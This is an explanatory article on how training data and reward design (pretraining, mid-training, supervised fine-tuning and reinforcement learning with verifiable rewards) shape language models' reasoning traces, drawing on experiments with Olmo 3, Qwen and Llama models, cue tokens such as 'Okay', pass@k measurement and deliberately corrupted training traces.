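# How Training Data and Reward Design Shape the Reasoning of Language Models

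## Reasoning traces and the training stages that shape them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Many current models write out their working before they answer a question, and researchers call this passage a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. It often reads like a person's notes, with a plan, a calculation, a doubt and a second try. Models learn these habits from the text developers train them on and from the scores developers assign to the models' output.

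A teacher needs 150 pencils, which come in packs of 12. How many packs should the teacher buy? One model may reply "13" and stop. Another may write that 150 divided by 12 is 12.5, settle on 12, then write "Wait", work out that 12 packs hold only 144 pencils, and change the answer to 13. It may then confirm that 13 packs hold 156 pencils, which is enough.

Training can produce either kind of reply from the same base model, meaning a model trained only to predict the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. From one base model, the institute built Olmo 3 Think, which writes a long trace before each answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The developers trained Instruct first on examples with traces, then on examples without them. Training on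 traces still improved its performance. An early version averaged 47.8 on ten benchmarks, against 44.5 for a version that had skipped the traces.

### Accuracy, form and faithfulness

That result is one reason to be careful with the phrase "reasoning behavior", which people use for at least three properties. Accuracy is how often the final answer is right. Form covers the trace's length, tone and language, and how often the model checks a result or backtracks. Faithfulness is how closely the trace matches the process that produced the answer. A model that met the pencil problem during training might reproduce the 13 and write a tidy calculation to go with it. The answer would be correct and the trace would look careful, but it would be unfaithful. Reading the trace more closely would not reveal this, so researchers need experiments that change the factors that might have produced the answer.

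The form of a model's reasoning and its accuracy often change together during training, so it is easy to assume that one caused the other. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The trained version wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, and the base model wrote it 0.3 times. The trained version's responses were also twice as long, and 19.3 percent of them were right, up from 10.0 percent for the base model.

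To test whether pausing caused the gain, the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at points fixed by a simple rule, and accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. Forcing it to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 percent of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, which was most of the gain. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the substituted tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6 percent were openers, pauses or the like. Counting the "Waits" in a trace is therefore a poor way to judge how well a model solves problems, though a pause in the right place may still help, since the rule inserted "Wait" whether or not anything needed checking.

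### Stages that imitate text

Developers usually train a reasoning model in several stages, and pretraining comes first. It takes most of the computing, at least 90 percent of it for an earlier Olmo generation according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The developer gathers trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower a single quantity, the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

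Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true or soundly argued. A model lowers its loss just as well by predicting a bad proof as by predicting a good one, so the reasoning it learns depends on the reasoning in the text.

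Most people who wrote the web pages did not have a model in mind, but the developer chooses which pages to use. For Olmo 3, which trained on nearly six trillion tokens at this stage, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and quality, then chose how often to repeat each group. One schedule they show drops the worst 40 percent of pages and includes the best 5 percent seven times. To set the balance of topics, they trained many small models on different mixtures, and the best mixture gave science, mathematics and software far more than their natural share.

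Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture held 100 billion tokens, of which about 8 billion were synthetic reasoning traces. The developers generated some of these traces by prompting two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with tasks designed to exercise particular habits, such as backtracking and self-evaluation. Although the stage is short, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after mid-training. This gain cannot be attributed to the traces alone, because synthetic mathematics text made up another 19 percent of the mixture.

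In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model still learns to predict tokens, but now they are the tokens of a chosen response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides each response in reasoning data into a rationale, or trace, followed by a final answer. The standard loss weights every token equally. If the trace has 5,000 tokens and the answer has one, nearly every term in the loss comes from the trace, so SFT strongly influences the form of the reasoning.

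Developers control supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by choosing the prompts, the writer of the responses, and the filters. Olmo 3 Think's SFT set had about 2.3 million examples. Its developers drew prompts from existing public collections and took most of the traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two openly released Chinese reasoning models. Training a student model on a teacher model's output is called distillation. The developers then removed traces that were incomplete or very repetitive and those with too many Chinese characters. The last filter influenced which language the model writes its reasoning in.

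### Stages that follow a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying text the developer supplies. Each response receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model a policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token given the prompt and the text so far. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, use this framing to describe different kinds of reward in the same terms. Rewarding only the outcome gives every token zero until the response ends, whereas rewarding steps gives rewards during the response.

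The general aim is to maximize expected reward without straying far from a starting policy:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score $r$ of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the current policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and averages the logarithm of this ratio. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would almost never write.

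Suppose the pencil problem has only two possible responses, the terse one and the long one, and the starting model writes each half the time. A policy that writes the long one 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 from the starting model. If the starting model had written the long response only 1% of the time, the same policy would have a divergence of 3.8. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. A larger value keeps the policy closer to the starting model and may slow its learning.

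The stages differ mainly in where $r$ comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices so that it can score any response. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to fine-tune on demonstrations, train the reward model on comparisons, and then optimize the policy against it with the fine-tuned model as the reference. The score therefore reflects the annotators' tastes and whatever the developer told them to look for.

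Some developers run the preference stage without human raters. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and always labeled the larger model's response as better, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. They trained on 200,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

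Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with an automatic check instead of preferences. A program called a verifier returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. For mathematics, Olmo 3's verifier uses an algebra library to compare the final answer with a reference answer. It ignores the working, so both replies to the pencil problem would earn 1. For code, the verifier runs tests. The developer chooses the problems as well as the checks. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the developer discarded problems the model already solved in more than 62.5 percent of attempts.

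The KL penalty is optional at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it, as several other groups had, and reported no instability. They used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. This variant still limits how much a single update can change the policy. Zhang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and preference stages and applied RLVR directly to a base model.

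### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Because a model samples its tokens, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard measure that allows for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Drawing $k$ responses and checking them gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number $n$ for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

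$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ responses from the $n$, and the numerator counts the picks that contain no correct response. Say a model answers the pencil problem ten times and gets it right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten responses, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones. So pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53.

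Chen and colleagues show that using the success rate of 0.2 to compute $1 - 0.8^3$, which gives 0.49, produces a biased estimate. The result is too low on average because the calculation treats the three picks as if the same response could come up twice. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the proper estimator requires the $n$ samples to be independent attempts at the same prompt, and that some users of the formula have wrongly set $n$ to the number of tests run on a single program.

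With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, ordinary average accuracy, which is what matters to someone who asks once and uses the reply. With $k = 128$ it measures coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 128 tries. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On a test of two problems, a model that always solves one and never the other scores 50 percent at any $k$. A model that solves each in 5 percent of attempts scores 5 percent on pass@1 and 99.9 percent on pass@128.

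To benefit from coverage, a user also needs a way to recognize the right response among the $k$. Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, wrote at least one working program for 77.5 percent of the problems in Chen and colleagues' test set when allowed 100 tries at each. When the researchers selected the program with the highest average log-probability from the 100, without running the tests, it passed for 44.5 percent of the problems.

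The distinction matters a great deal for judging what RLVR does. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 responses to each AIME problem from their base model and its RLVR-trained version, with these results:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model, % solved | After RLVR, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

Training nearly doubled performance in the first row but made no difference in the last. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the base model caught up with the trained model at a smaller $k$. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was already about nine points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. They concluded that RLVR makes correct responses more frequent without extending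 the range of problems a model can solve.

When $k$ is large, a model can solve a problem by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. A model benefits more from guessing when its answers vary more, and the base model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment gave 9.4 different final answers per 16 responses, compared with 8.0 after training. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out luck by reading the traces. For each model, they took the 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On similarly hard AIME problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model, but six problems per model are too few to show how much guessing raises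 either model's score at high $k$.

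## Reasoning habits learned from pretraining and mid-training text

Given enough attempts, base models often solve about as many problems as their RLVR-trained versions, so they must learn a good deal about problem solving from text before RLVR. To find out what they learn and from which text, researchers have steered base models with a few chosen tokens, retrained models on edited data, and studied why reinforcement learning helps some base models much more than others.

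### Two tokens that raise a base model's accuracy

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, began with a pattern in the responses of the base model Olmo-3-7B to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their prompt ended without a period, so most responses started by adding one. When a blank line came next, 71.6 percent of responses were correct. When a single line break came next, 24.8 percent were. For all other openings the figure was 45.6 percent. The model's overall accuracy is the average of the three, weighted by how often it used each opening:

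$$0.29 \times 71.6 + 0.56 \times 24.8 + 0.15 \times 45.6 \approx 41.5$$

By this arithmetic the model could score about 72 percent if it always started with the blank line, even if it continued each opening exactly as before. But perhaps it just writes the blank line more often when a problem is easy. To test whether the opening itself matters, the researchers supplied it and let the model write the rest, a technique called prefilling. The probability of a whole response is the product of two factors, where the bar means "given":

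$$P(\text{response}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{opening})$$

Training can change either factor. Prefilling fixes the opening by hand and leaves the model's way of continuing it alone.

The researchers chose the opening without looking at any correct answers. They first used beam search, which builds up likely sequences one token at a time, to list the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to write on 100 training problems. For each opening they then sampled 16 continuations on each of 30 problems and measured how far the final answers agreed, using entropy:

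$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a) \log_2 \hat{p}(a)$$

Here $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of the 16 responses that gave answer $a$. For the pencil problem, the entropy would be 0 if all 16 responses were "13", and 1 bit if eight were "13" and eight were "12". The opening with the lowest average entropy was a single token containing a period and a blank line, followed by "Okay". Its average was 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits when the model chose its own opening.

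Agreement among responses doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Starting on a new line with the word "Problem" also produced more agreement than no cue, at 0.80 bits, but only 6.3 percent of those responses were correct on MATH-500. The method still worked well for Olmo. When the researchers tried 500 openings and graded the answers, the best opening beat the one the method had chosen by only 1.1 percentage points.

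With the two tokens in place, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent. A version that the Allen Institute had trained from the same base model with RLVR, without fine-tuning first, scored 75 percent. The cue also helped on other benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| Benchmark | Base model, % correct | Base model with cue, % correct | After RLVR, % correct |
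|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

On MATH-500, the cue raised the base model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, only slightly, from 94.0 to 95.4 percent. The cue mainly made the model succeed more often there on problems it could already solve.

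Responses with the cue were also longer, averaging 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, so the extra reasoning might explain the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation. Some of the other openings on their list led to responses about twice as long as those with the cue, yet scored below the base model with no cue. The researchers also cut off every response at the same number of tokens and counted only answers given before that point. With the cue, the model was ahead from 1,000 tokens onward and reached the RLVR model's accuracy at about half that model's token limit. Ten random openings, five of them placed after the blank line, did not work as well as the cue, scoring between 27 and 47 percent.

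### What reinforcement learning changes

If an opening matters this much, RLVR might work largely by making the model more likely to write it. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with RLVR. They then gave each trained model and its base model the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities. The KL divergence was largest at the first two tokens of the response and small after that. Training raised the probability of Olmo's best cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's best cue ("Alright,") from 0.04 to 0.58.

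In another experiment, one model started a response and another finished it, with the second model taking over two tokens after the first blank line. When the base version of Olmo continued an opening by the RLVR version, it got 77.7 percent of MATH-500 right, slightly more than the 75.1 percent that the RLVR version got alone. When the RLVR version continued the base model's opening, accuracy was 43.7 percent, close to the base model's 41.7 percent alone. On this benchmark, nearly all of the benefit of RLVR came from how the response began.

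The habit can depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B with one prompt, under which it scored 89.7 percent on MATH-500 with or without the cue. Under a prompt that asked for the answer in a different format, it scored 54.3 percent without the cue and 92.4 percent with it. Testing only the second prompt without the cue would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

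Training adds more beyond the cue on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the cue recovered only about half of Olmo's gain from RLVR. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used a smaller model, opening with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain. The trained model's later token choices added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56 percent of the gain. Having the base model use its own first choice at those places, instead of sampling, added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, so most of the benefit came from the particular tokens the trained model preferred.

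The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues borrowed tokens at 4 percent of positions, which amounts to roughly 250 substitutions in an average response of 6,217 tokens. The average divergence can be small even with that many substitutions, and a long AIME solution probably has more places where one wrong choice ruins the answer than a typical MATH-500 solution does. Qwen3-14B fits this explanation less well, since it scored 30.0 percent on AIME 2024 with the cue and 26.6 percent after RLVR. However, that RLVR run lasted only 300 steps, used 7,500 problems and capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so the model may not have learned much from it beyond how to open a response.

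### Editing the training text

The word "Okay" contains no mathematical guidance, so its effect presumably comes from the text that accompanies it in the training data. It opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training text. According to *Mid-Think* (2026), such uniformity arises because DeepSeek and Qwen3 reasoning models commonly start their traces with "Okay" or "Alright", and developers use those traces to train new models, which pick up the same openings.

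A correlation between training data and a model's behavior does not prove that the data caused the behavior. Influence functions can estimate which documents affected an output, but Wang and colleagues tested causation more directly by changing the text and training again. They trained Olmo-3-7B from the end of pretraining on three short versions of mid-training, each with 10 billion tokens and the same document order and random seed.

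The first version used the original text, and the second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that replacement and also used "Okay" in place of the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 when the response begins with a period, a blank line and the word shown.

| Opening | Original text, % correct | "Okay" becomes "chicken", % correct | "Okay" also introduces questions, % correct |
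|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

After training on the original text, the model treated "Chicken" as the start of a sentence about chicken. When asked to factor an algebraic expression, it wrote a problem about boxes of nuggets instead. After training on the text with the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird", so the new use of the word had not displaced the old one.

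"Okay" kept its effect even though the word no longer appeared in the mid-training data. The probability that the model would write it unprompted after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but when the researchers supplied it, the model reasoned as well as before. Supplying "Okay" already raised accuracy at the end of pretraining, and mid-training increased the gain. At the end of pretraining, the model's most likely continuation of "Okay" was ", so I'm not sure", which suggests that ordinary text had probably already linked the word with informal deliberation. "Hmm" supports this explanation, since it opens only 13 of about 149,000 mid-training traces but worked nearly as well as "Okay".

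Removing the word therefore did not remove the habit, but giving the word a competing use did. In the third version, "Okay" led the model to write a new question and ignore the one in the prompt, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

Accuracy without any cue also rose after the edits, from 13.8 to 23.3 and then 26.7 percent, and this rise remains unexplained. The edited models began with a solution more often, but Wang and colleagues do not claim that this caused the rise. The same general gain may explain part of the improvement for "Chicken", but it can't explain most of it, because "Chicken" went from far below the no-cue score to well above it.

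The main effect persisted in further runs. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 76.9 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the unedited model. Replacing "alright" with "duck" gave a similar result. In SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another developer, reasoning traces made up only 0.55 percent of the final training text. Renaming "Okay" in those traces raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1 to 11.7 percent. When the researchers increased the share of traces to 10 percent, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 25.8 percent, level with "Okay".

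In SmolLM3, the effect of a cue also depended on the text before it. After "Okay" had replaced "Question:", the model scored 2.4 percent when "Okay" followed a blank line and 25.0 percent when it followed the tag that marks the start of a reasoning trace, where deliberation had followed in training. Position within the response mattered too. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an Olmo response gave 69 to 71 percent on MATH-500, but inserting it at the third paragraph or later gave 23 to 30 percent, which was worse than leaving it out.

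Instructions can become effective in a similar way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4 to 16.5 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for "Think step by step". The nonsense phrase had become about as useful as the sensible one, although neither helped the model much at this stage of training.

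Associations like these may lead a model to try fewer kinds of solution. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on grade-school problems, with half the solutions in words and half in Python. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model assigned increasingly high probability to one kind for each new problem, though nothing in the data explained the choice. Its pass@1 kept rising, but its coverage (pass@k at large $k$) eventually fell sharply. When every problem came with both kinds, coverage stayed much steadier. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model trained on one kind of solution per problem learns to choose based on incidental features of the problem and stops trying the alternatives.

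### Four habits and the Countdown game

Cues can only bring out what a model has learned. Wang and colleagues found no cue that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Under their main prompt, the grader could find no answer in 94 percent of the model's responses. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 18.7 percent, but every cue they then tried lowered it.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had already found that a Qwen model improved more than a Llama model under the same reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and were trained for 250 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and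 a small bonus for correct formatting. Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30 percent.

Qwen's responses grew longer and more accurate from around step 30, and at the same time it began to check and revise its work more often. Gandhi and colleagues tracked four habits:

- Verification: comparing a result with what the problem requires.
- Backtracking: dropping an approach after finding that it fails.
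- Subgoal setting: choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining: working from the target back to the given numbers.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the four habits in each response. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model that still backtracked little, so size alone does not seem to produce the habits. Qwen's more frequent use of them would explain the gap on Countdown, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes uses it in a response that earns a reward.

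To test the explanation, the researchers taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems using only specified habits, then fine-tuned the models on sets of 1,000 solutions. One set contained all four habits, one contained backtracking alone, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. When the fine-tuning set contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined.

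Two control experiments tested what had helped about the examples. In the first, the examples had either an empty trace or a trace of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so extra length did not help by itself. In the second, the examples showed all four habits but ended in wrong answers. Llama did as well as it had with correct answers, probably because the examples still taught it a way of searching, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only the searches that reached right answers.

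Counting phrases in a model's written reasoning is an imperfect way to measure its habits. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases such as "wait" and "on second thought", but calls this a surface measure, not yet validated against hand-made labels. A model acting as judge can recognize a revision that uses no stock phrase, but it can still judge only the written text. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so a falling count of written checks would not mean that it had stopped searching.

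### How often the habits appear in training text

Gandhi and colleagues next looked for the same habits in pretraining text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to examine 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there, perhaps because people who post a solution tend to leave out their failed attempts.

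The researchers then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the habits and one from documents that showed few of them. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen, but after the second it improved only a little. Both sets contained the same amount of mathematical text in the same format, so the difference in improvement must come from the reasoning shown in the text.

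The experiment provides less evidence about web pages as people wrote them, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. Its instructions explicitly called for the target habits in the first set but not in the second. Llama may therefore have learned the habits from Qwen's rewriting as much as from the original pages. Either way, very little text was enough. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contained almost a thousand times as many tokens of synthetic traces.

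### From small models to frontier models

All of these training experiments used small models by current standards. Gandhi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, the data-editing experiments used models with up to 7 billion, and the largest model in the cue experiments had 32 billion. The Countdown result also comes from a single game that rewards trial and error. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to carry over to other tasks, but note that the useful habits may differ in programming or creative writing.

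Frontier training pipelines also have more stages and run longer than the RLVR training in these comparisons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such pipelines may add abilities that no cue could bring out of a base model. Their tests on finished models cannot show whether this happens. The "Okay" cue added 1.6 percentage points to Olmo 3 Instruct's score on MATH-500 and changed Olmo 3 Think's by only 0.1, but Think already scored 96.5 percent and had almost no room to improve. The AIME results suggest that researchers should look for the contribution of later training on problems that a base model rarely solves, with or without a cue.

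Saying that a behavior was "already in the base model" can also obscure its origin. Olmo's mid-training traces include many written by reasoning models such as QwQ, so the base model was learning from text that earlier reinforcement learning had helped to shape. The cue already had an effect at the end of pretraining, so these traces can't fully explain it, but they may well explain why it grew. Finding out how much of a frontier model's reasoning has the same origin would require its intermediate checkpoints and training text. The Allen Institute publishes both for Olmo, which made the "chicken" experiment possible.

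## Fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning

Reasoning traces were a small part of Olmo 3's mid-training text, but in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a developer can train almost entirely on them. SFT data sets are often small enough that researchers can change one property of the traces at a time and retrain, to test which features of a teacher model's traces a student model needs.

### How developers build a data set

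Li, Cao and colleagues followed a typical procedure in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They started with public collections of competition mathematics and programming problems, had GPT-4o-mini grade the difficulty, and kept mainly the harder ones. A teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote a trace and a solution for each problem. The researchers compared the mathematical answers with reference answers, ran the code, and discarded every response that failed. This left 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 programming examples.

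They also used a public set of 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses made in a similar way. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did not previously write long traces, on this set raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, worked about as well.

For agents, which act through a series of clicks or commands, each example is a trajectory that records what the agent observed, wrote and did. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to explore six websites, invent 3,000 tasks and attempt them. The same model then judged the attempts, using hints about the expected outcome, and passed 2,322 of them. A 9-billion-parameter student trained on these improved from 31.0 to 41.5 percent on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.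 The student scored 37.0 percent when trained on unfiltered attempts and 33.6 percent when trained on filtered attempts without the written reasoning, so most of the gain depended on the reasoning text.

### Why imitation copies the teacher's form

A model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, then converts the scores to probabilities. At each token of the teacher's response, SFT adjusts the scores according to the gradient of the loss:

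$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$$

The last symbol is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. Training therefore raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to 1 minus the probability the student already gives it.

Suppose the teacher's trace for the pencil problem reads "so 12 packs. Wait, 12 packs hold only 144." After "hold only", a capable student might give "144" a probability of 0.99, so the push toward that word is just 0.01. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.01, the push toward it is 0.99. Because the student can already do the arithmetic, this example mainly changes when it checks its work. The student picks up the teacher's verbal habits along with its useful checks.

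The change in form can be very large. After training on 4,618 correct QwQ traces, Li and colleagues' student wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825. It used words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" 261 times per response, having never used them on these problems before. Its accuracy rose from 16.7 to 40.0 percent. Training the student instead on short worked solutions from an existing collection lowered its accuracy on all four mathematics benchmarks, including a drop from 84.8 to 70.4 percent on MATH-500.

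### Damaging the traces on purpose

To find out what the student had learned from, Li and colleagues damaged the 4,618 traces in different ways and trained a new student on each version. To change the structure, they had another model divide each trace into steps, with a new step at each self-check, backtrack or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. They did not change the written solution that followed each trace.

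| Training data | Average on four mathematics benchmarks, % correct |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Original traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 |
| All words such as "Wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

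Training on examples with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, while shuffling every step lowered it by 10.2 and eliminated the gain from training. The student trained on shuffled steps still wrote long responses full of phrases typical of reasoning. More than 92 percent of these responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

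Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. A trace that reaches a wrong answer may contain many sound steps and only one mistake, so the wrong-answer test removes less content than it seems to. The digit test also leaves usable information. When 70 percent of digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears 37 percent of the time, because some replacements match it, while each of the other nine digits appears 7 percent of the time. A student model that learns these proportions would still favor the right digit. Randomizing all the digits removes this advantage, and accuracy falls far below that of the untrained model. This damage to content produced the worst result in the experiment.

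Shuffling the steps also changes more than the structure, because if a step uses a result that now appears later, the student model learns to state results it has not worked out.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and three of them account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost to wrong answers. Removing 20 percent of the reasoning words also appeared to do more harm than removing half (62.3 against 65.9 percent). The losses of 10 to 22 points from severe structural damage are harder to attribute to chance.

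### How well the finding has held up

Later work supports the finding that student models can learn from flawed traces, as Llama did from wrong Countdown solutions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) treats this as an established result and tests it on more model families. Yu and colleagues describe one study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, and another in which incorrect traces helped models on unfamiliar kinds of problem. They also describe a study in which selecting traces for relevant and coherent steps worked better than checking only final answers.

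The evidence that a reasoning trace must be complete is weaker. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on 1,000 traces, either in full or with only the beginning and end of each. The model averaged 75.2 percent on three benchmarks with the shortened traces and 73.5 percent with the full ones. The full traces were limited to 20,000 tokens, so some may have lost their endings, which could explain part of the gap. But in a test with a larger data set and a smaller model, cutting about 20 percent of the tokens from the middle also raised the average, from 65.8 to 67.5 percent.

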